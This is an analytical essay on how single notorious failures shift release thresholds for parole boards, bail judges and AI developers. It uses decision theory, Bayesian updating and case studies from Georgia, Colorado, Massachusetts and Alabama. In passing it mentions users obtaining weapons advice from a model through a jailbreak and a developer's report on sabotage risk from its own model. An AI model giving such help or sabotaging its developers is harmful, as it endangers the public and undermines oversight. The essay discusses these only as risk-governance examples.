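# How Single High-Profile Failures and Outside Pressure Shift AI Deployment Thresholds

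## Release thresholds and how much one failure should move them

A release threshold is the highest risk of serious failure at which a decision-maker will still release a prisoner, free a defendant before trial or deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Few parole boards, judges or companies state it as a number, but their decisions imply one, and it can shift after a salient failure, meaning a single harmful outcome that receives heavy publicity. For example, if a parolee commits a murder and newspapers cover it for weeks, the parole board may begin refusing people it would have released a month before. Its members may have learned something about the risks they were running, or they may be overreacting to one case that should barely have changed their view of the next. The board releases fewer people either way, so telling learning from overreaction requires a standard for how far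 one failure should move a threshold.

### Parole, bail and AI deployment

Parole is release from prison before the end of a sentence, usually under supervision. Where the law allows sentences with a minimum and a maximum, such as "15 years to life", a board decides when to release the prisoner within that range. Caplan's *What Factors Affect Parole* reviewed research on American boards, much of it already more than twenty years old, and found that boards mainly weigh conduct in prison, the seriousness of the crime, criminal history, time served, mental illness and the views of victims. Some of these factors bear on future danger, while others have more to do with punishment or with who attends the hearing. In a Nebraska study that Caplan describes, prisoners were four times less likely to win parole if public opposition was present.

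A bail judge rules on defendants who have not yet been convicted. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) describes the usual American hearing, which takes place within a day or two of arrest, often by video link, and lasts a few minutes. The judge must by law release all but the most dangerous defendants while minimizing the risk that they miss court or commit a new crime. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as electronic monitoring, demand money, or refuse bail for the most serious charges. Demanding money often amounts to detention. In the Miami and Philadelphia cases the paper covers, the median bail was $5,000, and only 31% of defendants could meet the monetary conditions.

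A company deploys an AI model by making it available to users. A failure here means serious harm that the model causes or helps someone cause, for example by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require before the developers train a model further or deploy it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish reports explaining whether the benefits of training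 or deploying its models justify the risks. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that they have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

In all three settings somebody must act before the outcome is known, on evidence that is never complete.

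### Two errors and the line between them

A wrongful release lets out a person or AI system that then does serious harm, and a wrongful hold keeps back one that would have done none. Berk, in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions* (2011), stresses that a parole board with a given ability to forecast can reduce one of these errors only by committing more of the other. It could avoid every wrongful release by refusing everyone, or every wrongful hold by refusing no one. Any policy between those extremes implies a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other, even if the board has never discussed it.

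That price fixes the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a release ends in serious failure, C_R the cost of a wrongful release and C_H the cost of a wrongful hold, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × C_R. Holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_H, because a hold is a mistake only if no harm would have followed. Release is therefore the better choice when

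*p* × C_R < (1 − *p*) × C_H,

which rearranges to

*p* < C_H / (C_H + C_R).

If a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful hold, the risk threshold for release is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For a hundred prisoners who each carry an 8% risk, releasing them all leads to about 8 failures at 9 units of harm each, or 72 units, while holding them all leads to about 92 wrongful holds at 1 unit each, or 92 units. At a 12% risk, holding does less harm, with 88 units against 108 for release. This result is part of a general theory of decisions in which some errors are worse than others, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* develops for machine classification.

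The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how a board weighs the two errors. A board that refuses everyone whose risk is above 1% treats one wrongful release as being as bad as 99 wrongful holds, and we can ask its members whether they believe that. Treating the errors as equally bad implies a threshold of 50%, which hardly anyone would accept for violent crime. Yet Berk observes that those who built parole forecasts had almost universally treated the two errors as equally serious, without saying so. The ratio is a matter for public choice. Bushway's *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings* uses William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, to make the point that policymakers can specify the trade-off they want. Blackstone was writing about conviction, where punishing the innocent is the graver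 error, whereas people who set parole policy usually treat wrongful release as the worse error.

Arnold and colleagues write the bail judge's rule a little differently. Their judge releases a defendant when the probability of misconduct times its harm is no greater than the benefit of release, which includes savings on jail and the defendant's earnings. The two versions are equivalent if C_R is the harm of a failed release minus that benefit. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 10, the threshold is 10% in both.

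The formula fits some release decisions poorly. A parole board may keep a low-risk prisoner because its members think the crime deserves more years, a reason that does not depend on *p*. The formula is also hard to apply to AI because there is no agreement on how heavily to weigh a catastrophe, and a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" leaves whoever applies it to judge what risk is acceptable. Release is also not always a yes-or-no decision. Releasing a defendant with electronic monitoring, or a model with filters on its answers, lowers *p*, so a decision-maker can add these safeguards after a failure without changing the threshold.

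### What a decision-maker may have changed

When a board releases fewer people after a failure, any of three things may have changed. Its members may now think prisoners are more dangerous, which raises *p*. They may now think a wrongful release is worse, which raises C_R and lowers the threshold. Fear of blame can have the same effect, because members then weigh the harm to themselves as well as to the public. Or their ability to tell safe cases from dangerous ones may have changed.

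Release decisions alone do not show whether a judge's estimates of risk have changed or the judge now accepts a different level of risk. Arnold and colleagues show this algebraically. A judge who has a 10% threshold but overestimates every defendant's risk by 4 percentage points releases exactly the same people as an accurate judge with a 6% threshold. Better information would help only the first judge, because the second already estimates risk accurately and places a lower value on liberty.

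Telling cases apart more accurately can reduce both errors at once. In Pennsylvania, for example, the governor ordered a review after two parolees shot and killed two police officers in 2008, and the state later gave its parole board computer forecasts of whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, for a nonviolent crime or not at all. Berk (2016) evaluated the forecasts in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*. Among prisoners at their first hearing, the board paroled 62% when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one, a difference Berk thinks is probably too small to matter. The mix of people paroled changed more. A statistical model of the board's behaviour suggested that, with forecasts, it would have refused 17% of those it had paroled and paroled 48% of those it had refused. Once forecasts were in general use, the odds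 of arrest under supervision fell by about a third for violent crime and about a fifth for nonviolent crime.

Berk does not attribute all of this to the software. The board received the forecasts gradually, and months of discussion about them may have led its members to read the ordinary files more carefully. Even so, the case shows that a state can respond to a prominent failure without greatly reducing releases.

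Evaluators can also become less able to tell safe models from unsafe ones. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than the company would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone. A decision-maker who cannot tell models apart at all must assign each one the average risk, so the rule releases all of them or none.

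### Why the record is one-sided

A wrongful release produces a victim, a police report and perhaps an inquiry, but nobody can observe that a wrongly held prisoner would have committed no crime if released. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example, since detention removes the outcomes that a risk tool is supposed to predict.

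The share of outcomes that are missing can be large. In the bail data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance (a promise to return), and 15% of those failed to appear. Judges set bail for the other 31%, and fewer than half of that group got out. About 17% of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, and nobody could observe whether they would have returned to court if released. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method for doing so rests on unverifiable assumptions.

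Parole is unusual in that researchers can see what happens to people the board refused, because most of them are eventually released. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, trained a forecasting model on 4,168 men paroled by New York's board between 2012 and 2015, then tested it on 6,784 people whom the board had refused and who were later released when their sentences expired. The model predicted that 9% of the refused group would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7% were. The board was therefore right to see somewhat more danger in them than their files alone would suggest, but roughly 88% had no such arrest in that time.

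We can't conclude that all of those 88% were wrongly held, because some crimes lead to no arrest and the typical prisoner in the group served another nine months between the last refusal and release. Laqueur and Copus looked for a decline in risk over those months and found none. They also repeated their calculations assuming that refused prisoners were twice as dangerous as the model predicted. Even then, the board could have raised its grant rate, the share of decided cases in which it approves release, from 20% to 49% without increasing the rate of arrests, violent or otherwise, among those released. Their benchmark is based only on risk, but New York law lets the board consider other factors, so some of the gap may reflect punishment rather than error.

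Police arrested 21 of the 4,168 parolees for murder. Any of those 21 cases could have become front-page news, but a prisoner held a year too long almost never does. A Pennsylvania Gazette article on Michael Eric Ballard, a parolee who killed four people, describes how an error of that kind can push decision-makers towards the opposite error, filling prisons with people who posed no threat. Withholding a safe AI model is similarly hard to recognize as a mistake, because the good it would have done leaves no record either.

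### How far one failure moves an estimate

Suppose a board has released 1,000 people and 20 of them have failed, so its best estimate of the failure rate is 2.0%. It then releases one more person, who commits a terrible crime. If the cases are independent, so that one person's failure does not make another's more likely, the board can apply Bayes' rule by counting. It can represent its uncertainty about the rate as a beta distribution with 20 failures and 980 successes. The new case raises the number of failures to 21, and the estimate becomes 21 / 1,001, or about 2.1%.

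The change is small even compared with the existing uncertainty. With 1,000 cases on file, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.2% and 3%. The calculation also overstates the failure's effect, because it treats the bad case as the only one since the last count. If the board released another fifty people in the meantime and only one failed, as a 2% rate would predict, its record would be 21 in 1,050, still exactly 2.0%. Counting only the worst crimes doesn't change much either. A twenty-second murder arrest among the New York parolees would have raised that rate from 0.50% to 0.53%.

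A single case deserves more weight when the record behind it is short. One failure in 50 releases also gives an estimate of 2%, but a second failure in the next release nearly doubles it, to 3.9%. A case also deserves more weight when it exposes a problem that other cases share. For example, the board might have switched to a new filing system last month, making its long record a poor guide to current decisions. If there is a 5% chance that the system is losing psychiatric reports, which would raise the failure rate from 2% to 10%, the overall risk before any failure is 2.4%. After one failure, the chance that the system is faulty rises to about 21% and the overall risk to 3.7%. That is a much bigger jump than the one from 2.0% to 2.1%, and the sensible next step is to open the files. The estimate for everyone released under the new system rises to 10% if reports are missing and falls back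 to 2% if none are.

The same reasoning applies when a developer skipped a safety test, or when many copies of an AI model share one flaw. The investigation then usually matters more than the failure itself, because it shows how many other releases went through the same faulty step. A failure may also reveal that the harm is worse than anyone had assumed, which is a reason to revise C_R even if the failure rate has not changed.

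### Four tests for a shift

A shift in the threshold or in the estimated risk is calibrated if it is no larger or broader than the new evidence warrants. Four tests help to judge this: size, scope, consistency and persistence. They apply to both loosening and tightening. A decision-maker under heavy outside pressure can still pass them, because the old threshold may have been wrong.

A shift in the threshold is too large if it exceeds what the evidence supports. The board with a 10% threshold has just seen its estimated failure rate rise from 2.0% to 2.1%. If it raises every prisoner's estimate in proportion, only those whose estimates were between about 9.5% and 10% cross the line. The count of failures doesn't support cutting the threshold to 5% instead. That would make sense only if a wrongful release were now considered 19 times as bad as a wrongful hold, rather than 9 times as bad, and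 a defender of the change would have to say what the case revealed to justify the difference. Someone who sincerely holds the new ratio has made no statistical mistake, but then the argument is about values, and the failure only prompted it. In the other direction, 500 further releases without a failure would lower the estimate from 2.0% to 1.3%. A board that doubled its threshold because of a few quiet months would also be overreacting.

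Outsiders can't easily measure how far a release threshold has moved, because they see only the parole grant rate. That rate can fall even when the threshold stays the same, if the prisoners who come up for a hearing that year are more dangerous.

A shift is too broad when it extends to cases the failure has no bearing on. Missing psychiatric reports, for example, are a reason to re-examine only the people whose reports went missing. Anthropic's policy lists separate capability thresholds, with separate safeguards, for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. If users get weapons advice from a model through a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards), the company has good reason to strengthen those safeguards. Whether it has reason to change anything in the other categories depends on whether they rely on the same safeguards.

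New York's parole board did not treat equal risks consistently, at least if risk is measured by violence after release. Laqueur and Copus found that only about 1% of parolees who had served time for second-degree murder were rearrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those who had served time for third-degree burglary. They read this as a sign that the board was pursuing retribution or protecting itself from political backlash. A crackdown on murderers after a notorious parole case would therefore fall on some of the people least likely to be rearrested for violence.

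Arnold and colleagues tested whether bail judges applied the same release threshold to black and white defendants. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so a defendant whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would detain must have been close to the threshold. Among these borderline defendants, the rearrest rate before the end of the case was 18 percentage points higher for white defendants than for black ones. In effect, judges had required black defendants to be lower risk than white defendants to be released. Arnold and colleagues attribute this more to exaggerated estimates of risk than to prejudice, partly because both black and white judges showed the disparity and inexperienced judges showed it most.

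A shift in a release threshold should last as long as the reason for it. If a board adopts extra checks because of a faulty filing system, they should end once it has repaired the system and reviewed the affected cases. If the checks are still in force five years later, the evidence is no longer the reason. The opposite mistake is to drop a justified precaution because the newspapers have lost interest. Written policies make both mistakes easier to detect. Anthropic's policy, for example, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company keeps a public log of the changes. But the log covers only the written rules, and a company can apply the same wording more or less strictly from one model to the next.

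## What parole boards did after notorious events

Studies of two American parole boards found different responses to notorious events. In Georgia, the board became less willing to parole Muslim prisoners after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In Colorado, researchers detected no increase in how long prisoners waited for release after a parolee murdered the head of the state's prison system in 2013.

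### Georgia after 9/11

In *How do Parole Boards Respond to Large, Societal Shocks*, McConnell, Tan and Zapryanova (2024) used Georgia's prison records to find out whether the September 11 attacks changed how the state's parole board treated Muslim men. The board's five members review each prisoner's file one at a time, in random order, and three matching votes decide the case. The file records the religion that the prisoner reported on entering the prison system, so members could see who was Muslim.

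The board might have become stricter with everyone that winter, so McConnell and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in the parole rate for non-Muslims from the change for Muslims over the same period. The board paroled 72.3% of Muslims before the attacks and 63.6% after them, a fall of 8.7 percentage points. Its rate for non-Muslims rose from 71.0% to 74.4%. If the rate for Muslims had also risen by 3.4 points, it would have ended about 12 points higher than it did, a gap equal to 17% of the rate for non-Muslims before the attacks.

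McConnell and colleagues studied 4,832 Black men, 222 of them Muslim. They included only Black men because Black men made up 94% of Georgia's Muslim prisoners. They compared men whose files were ready in the six months after the attacks with men whose files were ready in the same six months a year earlier. All had been sentenced before the attacks, so harsher sentencing afterwards could not have affected the result. The estimate stayed at 12 points after they adjusted for the prison term recommended by the state's guidelines, the offence, the sentence, previous convictions, age and several other factors. Time in prison rose by about 200 days, or 23%, roughly the difference in time served between a first offender and someone with eight or more previous convictions.

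The size of the effect is uncertain because the data include so few Muslims. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1 to 23 percentage points for parole and 40 to 360 days for time served. The 12-point estimate for parole amounts to about 13 of the 110 Muslim men whose cases came up after the attacks.

The method works only if outcomes for the two groups would have moved in parallel without the attacks. That can't be proved, but McConnell and colleagues looked for evidence against it. They reran the analysis as if the attacks had come a year earlier and found no significant effect. Parole rates for the two groups had also moved in parallel from 1998 to 2000. They then assigned the label "Muslim" to prisoners at random 500 times. In the January 2024 version of the paper, only six of the 500 trials produced a larger fall in parole than the actual estimate, and none produced a larger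 rise in time served. The board had the same members throughout the main study period, and Muslim prisoners' disciplinary records did not get significantly worse.

The attacks were not a parole failure and gave almost no information about how often Black Muslim men on parole in Georgia committed crimes. A calibrated shift would therefore have been close to zero, so the board's shift fails the size test. It also fails the scope test, because it affected prisoners with no connection to the attacks, and the consistency test, because men with similar records fared differently depending on their religion.

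One defence of the board is that hostility towards Muslims had made life after prison harder for them, which could raise their risk of reoffending. McConnell and colleagues found no change in unemployment in the counties to which the Muslim prisoners would return, and these men's names sounded no more Muslim than those of other prisoners, so employers might not have known their religion. Both checks are indirect, and a county's unemployment rate is a weak measure of how its employers treat Muslims. McConnell and colleagues add that even if the risk had risen, a longer prison term would arguably be unjustified, because it would punish the prisoner for other people's discrimination.

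The effect was small for Muslims with a low predicted risk of reoffending and larger for those with a higher risk. This pattern is statistically significant for time served but not for the parole decision itself. The board may have begun to overestimate the risk posed by Muslims, or it may have become less willing to accept that risk. The pattern is consistent with both explanations, since either change would mostly affect prisoners near the threshold. McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that they would need data on board members' beliefs to distinguish prejudice from mistaken estimates.

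The shift also lasted into 2004–05. Muslims whose files were ready that year still served longer than expected from the comparison with non-Muslims, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.059). Other research that McConnell and colleagues cite found that the rise in hate crimes against Muslims after 9/11 faded much sooner.

### Colorado after the murder of Tom Clements

On 19 March 2013, a high-risk parolee murdered Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's Department of Corrections. If a single crime can make a parole board more cautious, this one should have.

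Gaes and Laskorunsky (2022), in *Factors Affecting Colorado Parole Release Decisions*, a report for the Robina Institute at the University of Minnesota, tested whether the murder changed how long prisoners waited for release. For each person who left prison, they counted the days between the parole eligibility date, the first date on which the law allows parole, and the actual release. They averaged these waits by week, from 16 weeks before the murder to 78 weeks after it, and ran an interrupted time series analysis. This method fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it, then tests whether the level jumps and whether the slope changes. Extending the first line past the event gives an estimate of what would have happened without it.

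The average wait fell by 31.8 days right after the murder (95% interval from a fall of 87.5 days to a rise of 23.8 days). The weekly trend also became less steep, by 2.8 days a week. Both changes were towards earlier release, but neither was statistically significant. These results are hard to reconcile with an immediate delay of more than about 24 days.

A slower reaction is harder to rule out. The weekly averages sometimes jumped by as much as 200 days, which could hide a sizable gradual change. The trend line for the period before the murder is based on only 16 weeks, during which the wait was growing by 2.3 days a week. Extending that line for 78 weeks would add about 180 days to the average wait, which is not a realistic forecast. Compared with a flat line, the trend after the murder was a fall of only half a day a week.

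Measuring only people who got out is also a problem. A prisoner whom the board refuses in April 2013 is missing from that month's data and appears only on release, perhaps years later. Suppose that in a normal week ten people leave prison 100 days after becoming eligible and another ten leave after 400 days, for an average of 250. The board then becomes stricter and refuses half of the second group. The average wait among those released falls to 200 days, so the board looks more lenient. Some of the refused prisoners will be released later in the 78 weeks, with longer waits, but others won't. The data also include people released because they had reached their mandatory release date, not because the board chose to let them out. They made up 46% of releases in the full 1995–2020 sample.

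Jeffrey Lin had argued in 2019 that the murder made the board more cautious. In the passage that Gaes and Laskorunsky quote, Lin says the state hired more parole officers, set up a unit to catch fugitives and required a response within two hours when someone tampered with an electronic monitor. Lin also writes that the board "became more conservative in its release and revocation decisions". Lin's evidence was a fall in the number of people on parole between 2013 and 2015. Gaes and Laskorunsky reply that closer supervision could have caused that fall by sending more parolees back to prison, even if the board released people as before. They say they are neither supporting nor challenging Lin's argument.

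The share of hearings that ended in release, before and after March 2013, would be a better test of the decision to release than the number of people on parole or the average wait. The number on parole also depends on how many people return to prison, and the average wait leaves out anyone still inside.

The Georgia and Colorado results are hard to compare because the Georgia study looked at a small group, Muslims, while the Colorado study looked at everyone. Muslims were under 5% of the Georgia sample, so a 12-point fall in their parole rate would have lowered the overall rate by about half a point, too little for an analysis like the Colorado one to detect. Colorado's board may also have become stricter with people who resembled Clements's killer, but there is no evidence either way.

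A much larger change took place in Colorado over a longer period. The average wait between becoming eligible for parole and leaving prison grew steadily from 1995 to 2006, when it was almost a year for people serving ordinary sentences. By 2020 it had fallen to about 150 days, even after Gaes and Laskorunsky adjusted for changes in who was in prison. They can't explain the reversal but suggest several possible causes, including new laws, political influence, crowded prisons and board members more willing to take risks. The board began using a risk assessment tool in 2012, six years after the wait began to fall.

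This drift makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. In a second set of estimates, which also adjusts for risk scores, the average wait was 293 days in 2012, 216 in 2014 and 245 in 2016. Anyone comparing 2012 with 2014 could conclude that the murder had made the board more lenient, while anyone comparing 2014 with 2016 could infer a delayed crackdown.

### Massachusetts and Alabama

Official grant rates are available for two states, Massachusetts and Alabama, where a parolee killed people and the governor or legislature then overhauled the board. Because this section covers only killings that led to an overhaul, the two cases show how far a grant rate can fall but not how often such crimes have that effect.

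On 26 December 2010, Dominic Cinelli, whom the Massachusetts parole board had paroled from three life sentences, killed a police officer, John Maguire, during an attempted robbery at a department store. Cinelli also died in the shooting. The board had voted unanimously to release him, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Massachusetts killing shines light on state parole boards* (2011). Governor Deval Patrick dismissed five members who had heard the case and appointed a new chairman, Josh Wall.

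The board's figures in Andersen (2014), *2012 Annual Statistical Report*, show that the grant rate for state prisoners was 66% in 2009, 58% in 2010, 40% in 2011 and 50% in 2012. For prisoners in county jails, who serve shorter sentences, it was 64% in 2010, 50% in 2011 and 59% in 2012. The murder happened in the last week of 2010, after the state rate had fallen from 66% to 58%, so not all of the decline can be a reaction to it.

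The number of approvals fell more sharply than the rate, from 5,168 in 2010 to 3,183 in 2011, partly because the board decided fewer cases. At the 2010 grant rate, the 6,661 cases it decided in 2011 would have produced about 4,210 approvals, so the lower rate accounts for only about half of the drop in approvals. The rest came from the smaller caseload, which according to Andersen depends largely on how many prisoners become eligible each year.

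People involved at the time disagreed about why parole rates fell. In WBUR's *After Board Shakeup, Parole Rates Down In 2011* (2011), Wall denied that the board was reacting to the murder and said members decided each case on its facts and the law. Leslie Walker, who ran a legal service for prisoners, blamed "the fear factor". Terrence Kennedy, a member of the elected council that confirms board appointments, called the decline a natural backlash but thought the new board was right to be more careful, particularly with prisoners serving life.

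Kennedy's distinction matters for the scope test. Cinelli had been serving life, so his case was somewhat relevant to how the board judged other violent prisoners serving life. It was much less relevant to someone serving a few months in a county jail, yet the county grant rate fell by 14 points. A broad slowdown would be easier to defend if the old board had handled all its cases carelessly, but it should then fade once the new members had better files.

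For most prisoners the tightening did fade. The combined grant rate for state and county prisoners fell from 63% in 2010 to 48% in 2011, then rose to 56% in 2012 and 58% in 2013. But the rate for prisoners serving life was still falling, from 33.1% in 2010 to 19.3% in 2012 and 14.3% in the first months of 2013, according to Boston Magazine's *Why Massachusetts' Parole System Requires Reform* (2013).

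Later boards reversed this. BINJ, a nonprofit newsroom in Boston, found that the board granted parole in 26% of its life-sentence decisions under Paul Treseler, 45.6% under Glorianne Moroney and 65.8% under the next chair, Hurley. All three boards had the same evidence from Cinelli's crime, so differences this large suggest that much depended on who sat on the board.

Wall credited the reforms with making parole safer. The share of parolees charged with a new crime each year had fallen from 5% to 3%, which Wall attributed to well-informed decisions and effective supervision. Refusing more people could also have lowered the share, because a board that releases only its safest candidates will see fewer of them fail. Refusing parole also has a drawback, because prisoners who stay until their sentences run out leave with no supervision. WBUR reported that the share of prisoners leaving this way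 rose by about ten percentage points between the last quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011.

Alabama's grant rate fell much further. In July 2018 prosecutors charged Jimmy O'Neal Spencer, a parolee, with killing two women and a child, eight months after his release. WBHM's *Parole denied for 90% of Alabama inmates, a new low* recounts that Governor Kay Ivey signed a law the following year that changed how the state appoints its three board members. Leigh Gwathney became chair that same year. The figures below come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026). Alabama's fiscal year ends on 30 September, so most of fiscal 2018 came before Spencer's arrest.

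| Fiscal year | Parole cases decided | Parole grant rate | Pardon grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,998 | 55% | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,993 | 53% | 80% |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 31% | 79% |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 15% | 27% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 10% | 57% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 8% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 20% | 63% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 23% | 67% |
| 2026 (to June) | 2,214 | 21% | 76% |

The same board grants pardons, mostly to people already out of prison, so the pardon rate offers a rough comparison. In 2019 the parole grant rate fell by 22 percentage points while the pardon rate barely moved, as one would expect if members had become nervous about letting people out. In 2020 both rates fell steeply. Spencer's crime had no obvious bearing on pardons, so the second fall looks more like the result of new members with stricter views. The crime may have led to their appointment, but a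 change in membership lasts in a way that fear among existing members might not.

The board had approved 3,730 people in fiscal 2018 alone, so one parolee's crimes can't have changed the estimated risk enough to justify a fall in the approval rate from 53% to 8%. Defenders of the board argued that the mix of prisoners coming up for parole had changed. *No Release* (Sanders, 2023) quotes state representative Matt Simpson, who said that the non-violent offenders had already gone and that those still coming up for parole were "the ones that don't need to be out".

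That can't be the whole explanation, because the grant rate also fell for prisoners convicted of non-violent offences. According to figures from another legislator, Chris England, in Alabama Political Reporter (2024), the board paroled 66.7% of Black and 63.8% of white applicants in this group in 2018. Two years later it paroled 21.7% and 29.6%. A triple killing is weak evidence about people convicted of non-violent offences, so the tightening was too broad. It also seems to have affected Black applicants more, since their grant rate went from slightly above that of white applicants to eight points below. These are raw rates, though, and differences in criminal records could account for some of the gap.

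By June 2026, almost eight years after Spencer's arrest, the parole grant rate was still less than half of what it had been. Short-term changes don't reliably show whether it is recovering. In July 2025, after Gwathney's term ended, the board approved 32.4% of requests over two days of hearings, up from 18.1% in June (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). The new chair did not attend either day, and the rate for the following fiscal year has so far been 21%.

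### Falling grant rates across the country

Parole has become harder to get in much of the United States since 2019, including in many states with no crime as notorious as Cinelli's or Spencer's. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, collected figures for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration. The latest grant rate was lower than in 2019 in 21 states and higher in seven. Boards also held fewer hearings. The total fell by more than 68,000 between 2019 and 2024 in the 25 states with usable data.

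These numbers make it risky to attribute one state's decline to one event. If grant rates fell in three-quarters of the states, a state that had a scandal in 2019 would probably have seen a fall anyway. Sanders, writing for the same group, attributes a drop in Mississippi to a single decision. In 2019 the board there paroled someone who had served 30 years and whose death sentence the state had commuted because of an intellectual disability. The release was unpopular, and by 2022 Mississippi's grant rate had fallen by 42% from its earlier level of 74%. Political pressure may well have contributed, but the pandemic began in the same period, and 20 of the 27 states surveyed had a flat or falling grant rate.

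Wang cannot fully explain the national decline but suggests two possible causes. Boards with vacant seats and growing caseloads may hold fewer hearings and rush the ones they do hold, and some laws make prisoners wait longer for a hearing. Either could contribute to the decline even if board members' views of acceptable risk have not changed. Smaller prison populations do not explain it, because many states have been refilling their prisons since the pandemic.

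The choice of years can also reverse the apparent trend. Georgia was one of the few states where Sanders found a rise, with a grant rate 17% higher in 2022 than in 2019. By 2024 the rate had dropped to 28%, the lowest on record, and the board was paroling 42% fewer people than in 2019 after 22% fewer hearings. A notorious crime in 2023 would fit the timing of this drop, but anyone blaming such a crime would need to explain why grant rates fell in so many other states without it.

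## How fear of blame changes a release decision

A notorious crime can make a parole board stricter even if its members learn nothing about risk, because it reminds them how a failed release could hurt them personally. When a parolee kills someone, the public knows the victim's name and can find out who approved the release, but when the board holds someone who could have been safely released, the public has no similar way to see the mistake or who made it. Members who fear blame therefore have a reason to refuse parole even when release would be better for the public.

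### The private threshold

In the earlier example, a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful hold, so the threshold is 10%. Suppose a board member fears blame so much that a wrongful release feels twice as bad, 18 units of harm instead of 9. The member's threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 18), or about 5%, although the prisoners are no more dangerous. If a hundred prisoners each carry an 8% risk, releasing them all would do the public 72 units of harm, and holding them all would do 92. The member counts the harm from release as 144 units and therefore refuses all hundred, which leaves the public 20 units worse off.

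Caring too little about prisoners has the same effect as fear of blame. A member who counts only half the harm of a wrongful hold has a threshold of 0.5 / (0.5 + 9), which is also about 5%, and a member who also fears blame would have a threshold below 3%. Release decisions alone can't show whether a member fears blame or cares too little about prisoners.

Most failures never make the news, so the fear of blame also depends on how likely publicity is. If one failure in a hundred becomes a scandal, a scandal has to carry 900 units of blame to add 9 units to the average failure. If a notorious case then leads reporters to look into every later failure, and the chance of a scandal rises to one in twenty, the expected blame per failure grows from 9 units to 45. The threshold drops from about 5% to below 2%. The member could defend every refusal as caution, even though their view of the prisoners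 hasn't changed.

### Who blames the decision-maker

In *Actor–observer asymmetry in perceptions of parole board release decisions* (2020), Yelderman, Lawrence and colleagues tested how people judge a parole board after a parolee commits murder. They randomly assigned 1,317 participants, in two samples, either to act as board members and make a decision that ended in the murder or to read about the same decision and outcome as members of the public. Participants in the public role judged the board more harshly overall, and the two groups differed on blame, responsibility, emotion and moral judgment.

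Participants were assigned to roles at random, so the gap probably comes from the roles rather than from differences between the people in them. But every participant dealt with a release that ended in murder, and nobody judged a board that had kept a harmless prisoner locked up. The experiment therefore can't show how much more blame a wrongful release attracts than a wrongful detention. The participants playing board members also had no job or reputation at stake.

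There is also reason to be cautious about the theory behind the experiment, which holds that people explain their own actions differently from other people's. According to the encyclopedia article *Actor–observer asymmetry*, the psychologist Bertram Malle reviewed 170 tests of that idea and found practically no difference overall. Those tests were mostly about how people explain behaviour, though, and people might still judge themselves and others differently when assigning blame for a killing.

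Decision-makers can also blame themselves. In an earlier dissertation, *Retribution through Punitiveness*, Yelderman (2016) examined what mock parole board members did after a parolee they had released committed a crime. Those who felt more responsible felt guiltier and blamed themselves more. Those who blamed themselves more also expected to feel more guilt in future and made harsher decisions about other prisoners. The time between the release and the crime did not predict blame.

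Yelderman interprets this as a causal chain from responsibility to harsher decisions, but learning could explain part of it. A mock board member whose only parolee went on to commit a crime might reasonably conclude that parolees in the exercise are dangerous or that their own judgment is poor, whereas a real board can weigh one failure against thousands of past cases.

In *I Set a Defendant Free And Got Blamed When He Raped Someone*, Ronald Kessler, a judge in King County, Washington, describes how it felt to be blamed for a release decision. In March 2013 he released a man charged with failing to register as a sex offender, although the prosecutor had asked for $30,000 bail. The man had not been convicted of a violent offence for about twenty years and had come to court voluntarily. A week later police arrested him on suspicion of kidnapping and rape. The Seattle Times printed Kessler's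 photograph on its front page, directly below the defendant's mugshot. Online commenters called Kessler "vermin", and a representative of the jail officers' union urged radio listeners to remember the case at the next judicial election.

Kessler then invited the reporter to sit on the bench during an ordinary morning of hearings. One defendant faced the same charge with the same bail, and Kessler released him too. The story shows how personal the blame can be, but also that a judge can withstand it. Kessler is not typical, since few judges would invite the reporter back or write about the experience. A judge who quietly became stricter would have little reason to do either.

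### How well judges choose whom to hold

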